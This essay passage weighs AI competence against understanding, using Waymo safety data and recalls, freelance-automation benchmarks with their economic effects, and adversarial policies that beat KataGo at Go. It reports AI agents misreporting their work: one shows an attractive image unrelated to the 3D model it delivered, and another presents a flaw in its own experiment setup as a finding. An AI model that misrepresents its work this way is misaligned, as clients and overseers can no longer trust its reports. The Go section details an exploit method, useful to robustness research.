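If crashes happen independently and the estimated human crash rate is exactly right, the intervals can be calculated from the crash counts, and the reduction in serious crashes is between 85% and 99%.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the official descriptions of several hundred crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That rate was 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%) than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. So the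 weakest row in Waymo's table probably reflects mostly other people's driving.

For human drivers in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the rate at 1.27. Most of the difference must come from Waymo's weighting towards busy districts, since the correction for unreported injuries is too small to explain it. The weighting is reasonable because people take taxis in those districts, but the 90% reduction Waymo reports for the city depends on it. With the lower benchmark, the reduction is about 76% for injury crashes and only 35% for reportable crashes of every severity.

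Critics also object to comparing the cars with the average driver. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can do better than average without being safe. Other critics, according to Infobae, say that new cars full of sensors will naturally do better than a human-driven fleet that includes old cars, and that the figures mainly show the value of automatic braking. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re in which, over 25 million miles, its cars still had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models.

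About half of the Waymo cars in the reportable crashes had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, finds that 28% of driverless crashes above a certain severity injured someone, against 66% of comparable human ones. When the driverless car had people in it, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. That 42% applies to how often a crash injures someone, not to the reduction in injuries per mile. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the seats, and crashes that set off an airbag are also down by 82%.

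Even allowing for these objections, the reduction is large, though its exact size is debatable. The objection about drunk and distracted drivers also helps explain how a machine with so little common sense can do so well. Those drivers understand what a red light is for, but that understanding doesn't help someone who is looking at a phone.

### How many miles would settle it?

Deaths are rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to show that a fleet causes fewer of them. Suppose the true death rate is r per mile. Over n miles the expected number of deaths is n × r, and if deaths happen independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−nr). A fleet with no deaths can be 95% confident of beating the rate r once that chance has fallen to 5%:

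e^(−nr) = 0.05, so nr = ln 20 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/r.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this calculation in 2016. They used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a higher rate of about 1.34 for 2022, which lowers the answer to 224 million. For injury crashes, Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 per million miles gives less than a million miles.

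Waymo was just short of 275 million miles at the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million a quarter, so it must have passed 275 million in July. But the formula assumes that nobody has died. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after a passing car hit him. The Waymo seems to have done nothing wrong, but the human death rate includes crashes like this too. With one death, the condition becomes e^(−nr)(1 + nr) = 0.05, which requires 435 million miles. Waymo would reach that total in spring 2027 at its present pace. With two deaths, the requirement rises to 578 million miles.

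The national rate is also a rough comparison, because it includes freeways and country roads. The data of Teoh and colleagues imply that human-driven vehicles on ordinary streets in these cities are involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo has had only one, the chance that a fleet no better than human drivers would have had so few is less than 2%. With two, the chance would be about 6%, so one more crash could make the result much weaker. Waymo says that it has too few miles to report deaths separately. The miles also span several versions of the software, so only some of them are evidence about the newest version.

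### School buses, floods and police officers

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, opened an investigation into a Waymo driverless car that had stopped beside such a bus and then driven round the front of it while children were getting off. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the lights and sign were not visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*

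Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars that December by updating their software. It had designed the earlier version to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the recall report's explanation that the software, after stopping for a school bus, sometimes "reasoned that it should proceed in order to cease impeding the other vehicle".

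The school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents that November after software changes meant to fix the problem, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises federal accident investigators' preliminary findings on another incident in the city, one morning in January 2026. A Waymo stopped for a bus and sent its remote staff the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Michigan wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. On 9 November NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had worked, since most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterwards. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over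 school bus safety violations*.

Waymo issued another recall after an empty car in San Antonio drove into a flooded stretch of road during a storm in April 2026 and ended up in a creek. The software could detect standing water and slow down, but on faster roads it might then keep driving into it. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* describes the immediate remedy for all 3,791 cars as tighter weather restrictions and new map data to keep them away from places that flood.

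During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars failed in the opposite way, stopping when they should have moved. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that they halted in traffic and caused gridlock. Waymo said at the time that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send staff a request to confirm this, and that the requests had come in faster than staff could answer them.

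Freeways have been the most persistent problem. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo recalled its cars in June 2026 because some had driven past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones. In November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the taxis from the state's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that three cars had driven into restricted construction zones and a fourth had tried to pass a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. Within days Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts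 the number of cars at 4,488.

### Do these failures show a lack of understanding?

Breaking a rule is not enough to show a lack of understanding. Investigators found that six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the stopped bus in Austin that January morning, and people were presumably driving at least some of the others. The driver's reason for breaking the rule matters more. A person who passes a school bus is probably impatient or not paying attention. Someone who stopped for the bus, saw the lights, and then drove on as a courtesy to the bus would be very odd. Software could conclude that driving on was courteous only if nothing in it connected the lights with children crossing the road, which is the sort of dependence that a model-based account of understanding requires. Similarly, in the flood, the software connected water with slowing down, but apparently did not connect deep water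 strongly enough with losing control of the car.

The blackout also relates to another item on the workshop's list, carrying knowledge over to a new situation. A person who learns at one junction that the power is out does not need to ask again at the next.

The cars still handle ordinary traffic well. They had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 404. Because no two moments at a busy intersection are quite alike, this record is good evidence of robust competence in ordinary traffic, and of understanding in the ability-based sense. The cars understand how vehicles and people move, but are much weaker at understanding what people mean by cones, closure signs and raised hands.

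Whether a repair adds understanding depends on the kind of repair. Keeping the cars out of areas that flood is enveloping, and doesn't improve the software's understanding of water. A special rule for school buses is like a new entry in the LOOK-UP table. Retraining on thousands of varied examples could produce something closer to EQUATION, which would also give the right answer in cases nobody had thought of. Outsiders can't see which kind of repair Waymo has used, but they can check whether it carries over to related cases. The record so far is not encouraging. Anyone who understood closed ramps would also understand closed lanes, but closed ramps led to a recall in June and closed lanes led to another in November.

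But a fleet may manage without that understanding. Someone who drives 850,000 miles in a lifetime has about an 8% chance of meeting a situation that arises once in ten million miles, and would have only common sense to handle it. Waymo's fleet, at 50 million miles a quarter, will meet the same situation about five times every quarter, and one software update can then correct every car. When situations recur, fixing failures one by one can replace much of the common sense a person would need.

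Fixing failures after they happen works only if the first ones do little harm. The taxi that ended up in a creek was empty, but another could hit a child in front of a school bus. New places and new kinds of road also bring new situations, so the repairs may never be finished. Mitchell was right that such systems would go wrong in rare situations in ways that people do not, but so far these failures have restricted where Waymo can operate more than they have raised its injury rate. It no longer drives on Californian freeways, and it suspended its service in San Antonio after the flood. At its present pace, it drives about 200 million miles a year, or roughly one for every 15,000 that Americans drive.

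## Paid freelance projects and the size of the economic effect

Image generators and driverless taxis each do one kind of work. An economy contains thousands of kinds, so AI could completely disrupt one market and hardly change national income. Whether AI noticeably changes the whole economy depends partly on how many tasks it can do cheaply, and partly on how much the tasks left to people slow down everything else.

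### Tests that ignore understanding

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million. According to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023), the AI would have to invent a product, plan an online business, find a manufacturer and put the item on sale. Suleyman wanted the task to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* explains that he was looking for "artificial capable intelligence", the ability to set goals and complete complex tasks with little human help.

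Suleyman expected an AI to pass the test within two years. The test does not measure understanding, and a single success would be weak evidence even of competence. A fair bet at nine to one would turn $100,000 into $1 million one time in ten, so if a hundred AIs each made that bet, about ten would pass.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues published the same year, disregards understanding on principle. It judges capabilities, not processes, so a system could count as artificial general intelligence without thinking as people do or being conscious. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that the framework grades depth of performance separately from breadth, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. The depth scale runs from "emerging" to "superhuman" and refers to percentiles of human performance. The same paper objects that Morris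 and colleagues describe what a good set of tests would be like without supplying one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the framework, says it is still unclear how far AI systems are from matching human abilities.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) offers a more practical test of breadth by measuring how often AI agents can complete real freelance jobs. These agents are programs that use a language model to carry out many-step tasks with software tools. To build the test, the team hired 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After discarding unsuitable projects and adding a few dozen from elsewhere, they had 240, in fields such as architecture, video, product design, games, audio and data analysis. Each project consists of a brief, any files the freelancer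 needed, and the finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

Three evaluators independently compare an agent's work with the professional's and ask whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent succeeds if most of them judge its work at least as good. The evaluators spend about 11 minutes on each comparison and agree 94% of the time. For the first results, Mazeika and colleagues also rechecked every apparent success.

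The choice of projects lowers the score in some ways and raises it in others. Mazeika and colleagues left out most writing jobs because AI could already do many of them, which makes the test harder than freelance work in general. They also left out jobs that require teamwork or talking to the client, which makes it easier. Each brief came from the freelancer who had done the job, so it contained everything the agent needed, and the test did not measure whether an agent could find missing information.

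In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%) and would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. The agents' few successes were mostly in sound editing, logos and other images, reports, and interactive charts. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model it released in November 2026 scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects. It also reports scores of 21.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With so few projects, chance could move a score of 41% by about six points either way, which is small compared with a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months.

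The rise came from more time, software and money as well as better models. The 2025 agents that worked through a graphical desktop had an hour per project by default, while the Center for AI Safety gave the newer ones up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a bigger budget. The Center also found that an agent's chance of success was no lower on projects that took humans longer. By mid-2026 the agents' competence was broad but not yet general. They could finish in minutes some digital art and code that would take a person hours, but they still could not transcribe music or test a fast-moving game by playing it.

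### Tools, skill or understanding?

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' complaints about the 2025 agents into overlapping groups. They found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies in 14.8%. The inconsistent work included a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

Corrupted files most likely come from a problem with tools. Inconsistencies look more like a lack of understanding in the model-based sense, since an agent with a single model of the house could have drawn every view from it. If so, about 18% of the work shows trouble with tools and about 15% shows a lack of understanding. But at least two-thirds had neither fault, and a label such as "poor quality" could cover a lack of skill, tools or understanding, so the counts can't show which was the main cause.

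Even single examples can be hard to classify. One agent delivered about eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. Video generators of the time typically made clips of about eight seconds, so the tool probably explains the length. But an agent that understood the request could have joined sixty clips together, or at least reported that the video was too short.

Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to the agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking meant looking round a building or playing a game. The Center for AI Safety later let agents take screenshots, and added a second agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. The Center says this improves the results. If so, the models could recognise some of the faults they had been leaving in their work.

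Some of the later failures look like a lack of craft. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, which is pointed at both ends. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, built a malformed 3D model of the room. It then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was not based on the 3D model, which a client would discover only by opening the 3D file.

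There is no mechanical check for such work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its average score for older agents matched that of the human judges. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from the human judges. It ranked the agents well, but anyone relying on it would have accepted a lot of bad work. People still have to do the checking described in the competence side's third premise for this kind of work.

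A clearer case of missing understanding comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do and marked the results by the standards applied to employees. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run an experiment on other language models. It allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as a major finding about what the models could do, ignoring the effect of the limit it had set.

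Meeting 65% of the requirements saves much less than 65% of the labour, because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. Epoch has partly automated one job, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right the first time. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for employees.

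### From tasks to a whole economy

Economists have a simple formula for turning results about tasks into an estimate for a whole economy:

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's costs spent on the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

If a country spends $100 producing its output, and AI makes $5 worth of tasks 20% cheaper, the country saves $1. The same output now costs $99, so productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital combined) has risen by about 1%.

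Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used this formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took from Eloundou and colleagues an estimate that AI could help with 19.9% of tasks in the American economy, weighted by pay. A study of computer vision suggested that automating 23% of such tasks would be worth the cost within ten years. Experiments on writing and customer support suggested that AI saves 27% of the labour on a task, and labour makes up about 53.5% of the cost. So:

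- tasks affected: 0.199 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6%
- cost saving: 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144, or 14.4%
- productivity gain: 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

Acemoglu then lowered his estimate from 0.66% to about 0.53%, because the experiments used tasks that are easier to learn than many others AI would have to do. In an American economy of about $29 trillion, 0.66% is worth about $190 billion a year, but a gain of that size spread over ten years would hardly show in national statistics.

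The inputs now look low. The table below replaces them one at a time, and each row keeps the changes above it.

| Change | Tasks affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 41.3% of exposed tasks worth automating, instead of 23% | 8.2% | 14.4% | 1.2% |
| Workers do 50% more per hour on these tasks | 8.2% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| AI can help with half of all tasks, instead of 19.9% | 20.7% | 17.8% | 3.7% |
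| AI does the tasks outright for a quarter of the labour cost | 20.7% | 40% | 8.3% |

The 41.3% is Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index. It is only a rough substitute, since a task that AI can do may still not be worth automating, and freelance projects are not a sample of all work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a range of 15% to 50% from a review of productivity studies, and the 50% is the top of that range. Half of all tasks is roughly what Eloundou and colleagues estimated when they counted software built on language models. The last row compares the $150 that the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 for each project with the average human price of $633.

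The bottom row comes to about 0.8% a year, which would roughly double America's recent productivity growth. That would visibly change the whole economy but not transform it. The formula has no term for understanding, so understanding matters only if a lack of it keeps AI out of some tasks or reduces the savings.

The formula is an approximation for small changes, so it becomes less reliable towards the bottom of the table. It also omits products and discoveries that would not exist without AI. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu left out the most important effects, and that even a mild shift towards computing in research and development could double productivity growth. This would matter most if AI came to do AI research.

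### The tasks that remain

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic job tasks, while AI's economic impact remained muted. This may be because such tests don't represent real work well, but economists also point to bottlenecks. When a product requires several tasks, speeding up one of them leaves the producer waiting for the others.

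A software team might spend ten hours on each release, four writing code and six deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. If AI makes writing the code ten times faster, a release takes 0.4 + 6 = 6.4 hours, and the team can produce 56% more releases. Another tenfold improvement cuts the time only to 6.04 hours. Even if writing the code took no time, the team could produce at most 67% more releases.

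More generally, if AI does a share s of the work at no cost, and people move to the work that remains, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). Automating 41% of the work raises output by a factor of 1.7, automating 90% raises it tenfold, and automating 99% raises it a hundredfold. Automating the last few tasks adds far more output than automating the first few, which is a good economic reason to accept the comprehension side's first premise, that the largest effects need general competence. But a tenfold rise in output would transform any economy, and AI could produce one even if people still had to do a tenth of the work.

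The software example assumes that one kind of work cannot replace another at all. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero when a process needs its inputs in fixed proportions, and it rises as replacement gets easier. Demirer and colleagues estimated it for software using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier.

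Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work alone, produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits, which are saved batches of changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. The estimated elasticity was 0.25, which means that human effort is hard to replace. If AI-assisted work A and human work H count equally and both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

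output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Raising A to 2.8, which matches the 180% increase in commits, raises output by only 24%, and no value of A could raise it by more than 26%. This simplified version has one stage rather than the several in the paper's model, but it shows how a large gain in writing code can become a modest gain in finished software.

Bottlenecks may not explain the whole gap. A developer who can produce code with little effort may save many changes of little value, in which case the number of commits overstates what AI has added. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. Either the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet. They cite a similar pattern in books, where new releases on Amazon tripled between 2022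 and 2025 while average quality fell.

The study mainly covers public code, so it could have missed gains in the software that companies write for themselves. It also doesn't show why people remain the bottleneck. Reviewers may understand the code in a way that AI does not, or companies may want a person to be accountable for what they release.

### Machines that don't resemble workers

The task formula and the Remote Labor Index both concern work that people already do. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that machines need not be like people to be valuable. He imagines an inventor in ancient Greece who automates every job of the time. People would have plenty of clay pots and tunics without working, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from things nobody could do before. A machine that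 does something new has no human worker to imitate, and there is no obvious reason why it should understand anything as a person would. Brynjolfsson also warns that machines that copy people tend to weaken workers' bargaining power.

When electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, those people could train for work that calculators could not do. Mazeika and colleagues think AI may differ here too, because an AI that could do all current remote work, without having been trained to pass the test, could probably do the new jobs as well. This again depends on general competence, which the comprehension side says requires understanding.

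Narrower machines can still displace people, and the economy may gain very little when they do. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019) call this "so-so" automation and give examples such as automated telephone service and supermarket self-checkouts. If a machine does a $200 job for $190, the worker loses $200 and the customer saves $10. If it does the job for $10, the worker still loses $200, but the customer saves $190 to spend on other things, some of which will pay for other people's work. New kinds of task can also create jobs. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

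The Remote Labor Index suggests which kind of automation freelancers face. Imagine a client who tries an agent first and hires a freelancer if it fails. This saves money on average if

cost of running the agent + cost of checking its work < chance of success × freelancer's price.

For the median $200 project in 2025, the right-hand side was 0.025 × $200 = $5. Running an agent cost $2.34 on average, and 11 minutes of checking at $21 an hour, roughly what the freelancers earned, cost about $4 more. The total of about $6 exceeded $5, so trying the agent lost money even though running it cost only about 1% of the project's price.

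At Fable 5.2's success rate, the right-hand side is about $83. If a run costs $70 and checking still costs $4, the client saves an average of $9 per project while freelancers lose $83, which would be so-so automation. At $10 a run, the client would save $69 and freelancers would still lose $83. Anthropic charges a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1, so the client's share of the benefit may grow quickly.

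## Go programs that beat champions and lose to amateurs

People who deal with image generators and driverless taxis seldom try to make them fail, because clients want a good logo and most drivers want to avoid a crash. Researchers, however, have looked for ways to beat the best programs at the board game Go. They found one simple enough for an amateur to use, even though no human champion can match these programs at ordinary play.

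In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. The opponent captures a group by filling its last liberty, which removes all its stones from the board. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty spaces that the opponent cannot fill at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

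### How KataGo chooses a move

In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. KataGo, a free program that David Wu released in 2019, works in much the same way and is stronger. Its neural network estimates how promising each move in a position is and how likely the player is to win. The network learned from tens of millions of games that KataGo played against itself.

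KataGo also searches ahead, examining one future position at a time. To decide where to look next, it gives each move a score, which in simplified form is

average estimated chance of winning + promise × √(positions examined so far) ÷ (1 + positions examined after this move).

Suppose KataGo has examined 100 positions, 79 of them after move A and 19 after move B. Move A has an average of 0.60 and a promise of 0.5, so it scores 0.60 + 0.5 × 10 ÷ 80 = 0.66. Move B has an average of 0.55 and a promise of 0.3, so it scores 0.55 + 0.3 × 10 ÷ 20 = 0.70, and KataGo looks further into B. The network directs the search, but the search can correct the network if it reaches a disastrous position that the network did not predict.

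*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the network alone plays like a weak professional. It also estimates that when that year's version searches 512 positions per move, it is more than 600 rating points stronger than the best human, which implies that it would win about 97% of games against that player.

The gap between KataGo and the best human players was still there in July 2026, when the world number one, Shin Jin-seo, played KataGo with two extra stones at the start. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that he had asked for them because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". He lost the first game and won the next two. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he still was not confident that he would beat it consistently with two stones.

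### An opponent that wins by playing badly

Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It began with random moves and played about a million games, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. At first it would have lost every game to the full version of KataGo, so the team started it against early, weak versions and moved it to stronger ones as it improved.

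The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind, since the game ends if both players pass. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search. The team added a rule against passing too early and trained another attacker, which won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

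The attacker is bad at Go. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it had a beginner's rank. It beats KataGo by building a small group that looks dead and letting KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game the team analysed, this took more than a hundred moves, and KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of such a game, and often falls only one move before the capture.

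Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on the server, a version of KataGo. He even won after giving it nine extra stones, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose. By comparison, Shin, the world's best player, needed two extra stones against KataGo, although the comparison is rough because he played a later version.

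The trick has since become well known among professionals. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a livestream in which former world number one Ke Jie said you can beat top programs by playing like an idiot. Ke, who lost to AlphaGo, said he would certainly have won if he had known this.

### Counting liberties round a ring

Wu offers a plausible explanation in a discussion of the essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board received information only from its neighbours. He suggests that the network counted liberties by passing totals along the stones. If a stone received a count of three from the east and had one liberty of its own, it passed a count of four to the west. This method gives the right total for a line of stones, with or without branches.

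On a ring, the running total of liberties comes back to where it started. Suppose a large ring has four liberties, so the opponent can capture it in four moves. Nothing marks those four as already counted, so the total may rise to eight on the second lap and twelve on the third, making the ring look very safe. A correct method would have to track which points it had counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, so the simpler method is almost always good enough.

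Wang and colleagues broke the ring by changing a single stone. The liberties, the best next moves and the fate of every group stayed the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. A few parts of the network's 26th layer also responded strongly to the change. These results show that the ring affects KataGo's evaluation, but not that double counting is the reason. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation.

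Deeper search only partly protects KataGo. In eight of ten positions where it had made its losing move, it found a winning move when it examined 500,000 positions instead of 1,600. But in five positions from games it lost while examining a million positions per move, it found no winning move even after examining a billion. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search tends to spend little time on moves that would save it. The attacker also adapted to deeper search by setting traps that became inescapable earlier, about eight moves before the capture against the version that examined ten million positions, compared with about six against the shallow version.

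### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker almost never won. But after more training against the repaired program, it won 47% of games, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They wanted a program that would never lose from a position where a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably win, but none of the repairs achieved this.

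| Repaired program | New attack | Positions per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on rings, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Trained on rings, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Trained on more attacks, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
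| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Another ring | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

*Beyond the Board* (2024) describes the gift attack, which does not need a ring. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones and then tries to recapture. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and the attacker brings a dead group back to life. The network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, and KataGo would have gained nothing from the exchange even without the rule.

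For the second repair, the team trained KataGo against an attacker, trained a new attacker against the result, and repeated this nine times. The final program usually beat all the earlier attackers. New attackers still beat it with rings of slightly different shapes, which are no harder for people to handle than the old ones.

The third repair tested part of Wu's explanation. A transformer can directly combine information from distant parts of the board, so if convolution were the whole problem, a transformer should be able to avoid it. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch to about the level of top human players, and it also lost to ring attacks. They think self-play is a likely cause. If neither side detects the danger to a ring, neither will exploit the other's rings, so practice games won't reveal the mistake.

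The repairs made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move won 4% when it searched 4,096. Pelrine beat the December 2023 version by hand when it played without search, but *Adversarial policies in Go* notes that the attacker must play more precisely when the program searches more, and that people find this difficult to learn.

Another design mixes convolutional and transformer layers. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that it cut the original attacker's average success rate from 70% to 24%. That is a large improvement against a known attack, but KataGo's first repair also worked well until someone trained a new attacker. KataGo had moved to transformers by September 2026. They may make it stronger, but Tseng and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that they will make it safe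 from rings.

### A missing concept or a blind spot?

One reading is that KataGo never learned the concept of a living group, only patterns that usually go with being alive, and that these patterns were enough to beat every human champion. This would be an extreme case of competence without understanding. The failed repairs support this reading, because a person who understood why one ring was in danger would see the same danger in a longer ring, or in one on the other side of the board.

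The other reading is that KataGo understands most positions but has a blind spot, as people do. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even to someone who has measured them, but we don't conclude that people have no concept of length. Wu points out that KataGo handles similar groups correctly when the surrounding stones don't form a large ring, which is what we would expect if its blind spot were specific.

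A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* adds that the contest was unfair, because someone who could play millions of games against a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen might find a way to beat him too. This is a good reason not to infer too much from a single weakness. But Pelrine did not need millions of games once he knew the trick, and a human champion who lost to it once would probably not lose to it fourteen times.

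If Wu is right, KataGo's network has a rule connecting a group's safety with its liberties, and the rule works on countless boards the network has never seen. That makes KataGo more like EQUATION, the falling-object formula that leaves out air resistance, than like the table LOOK-UP. In the model-based sense, KataGo understands something, but something slightly different from what a human player understands. A player knows that a liberty is a point on the board and so can't be counted twice. KataGo's rule gives the same answer unless the stones form a large ring. The illusion comparison is right about most positions, but it makes the gap sound easier to work around than it is, because a person who distrusts their eyes can use a ruler, while KataGo's search depends on the same network that misjudges the ring.

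### Someone looking for the weak spot

If a dangerous ring turns up in one ordinary game in a thousand, KataGo can lose every one of those games and its average results will hardly change. But an opponent who knows how to make a ring can produce one in nearly every game, and KataGo will then lose almost all of them. Average-case performance is how well a system does in the situations that normally arise, while adversarial performance is how well it does when someone chooses the situations to make it fail. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Wu says that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

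For much ordinary commerce, a system's average performance matters most. A student who uses KataGo to review games loses almost nothing from its misjudgment of ring-shaped groups, and a driverless taxi meets rare situations only about as often as they arise by chance on the road. A bank's fraud detector is different because thieves will keep trying until something gets through, then repeat it. Even a shop's refund chatbot has this problem if customers can make money by fooling it.

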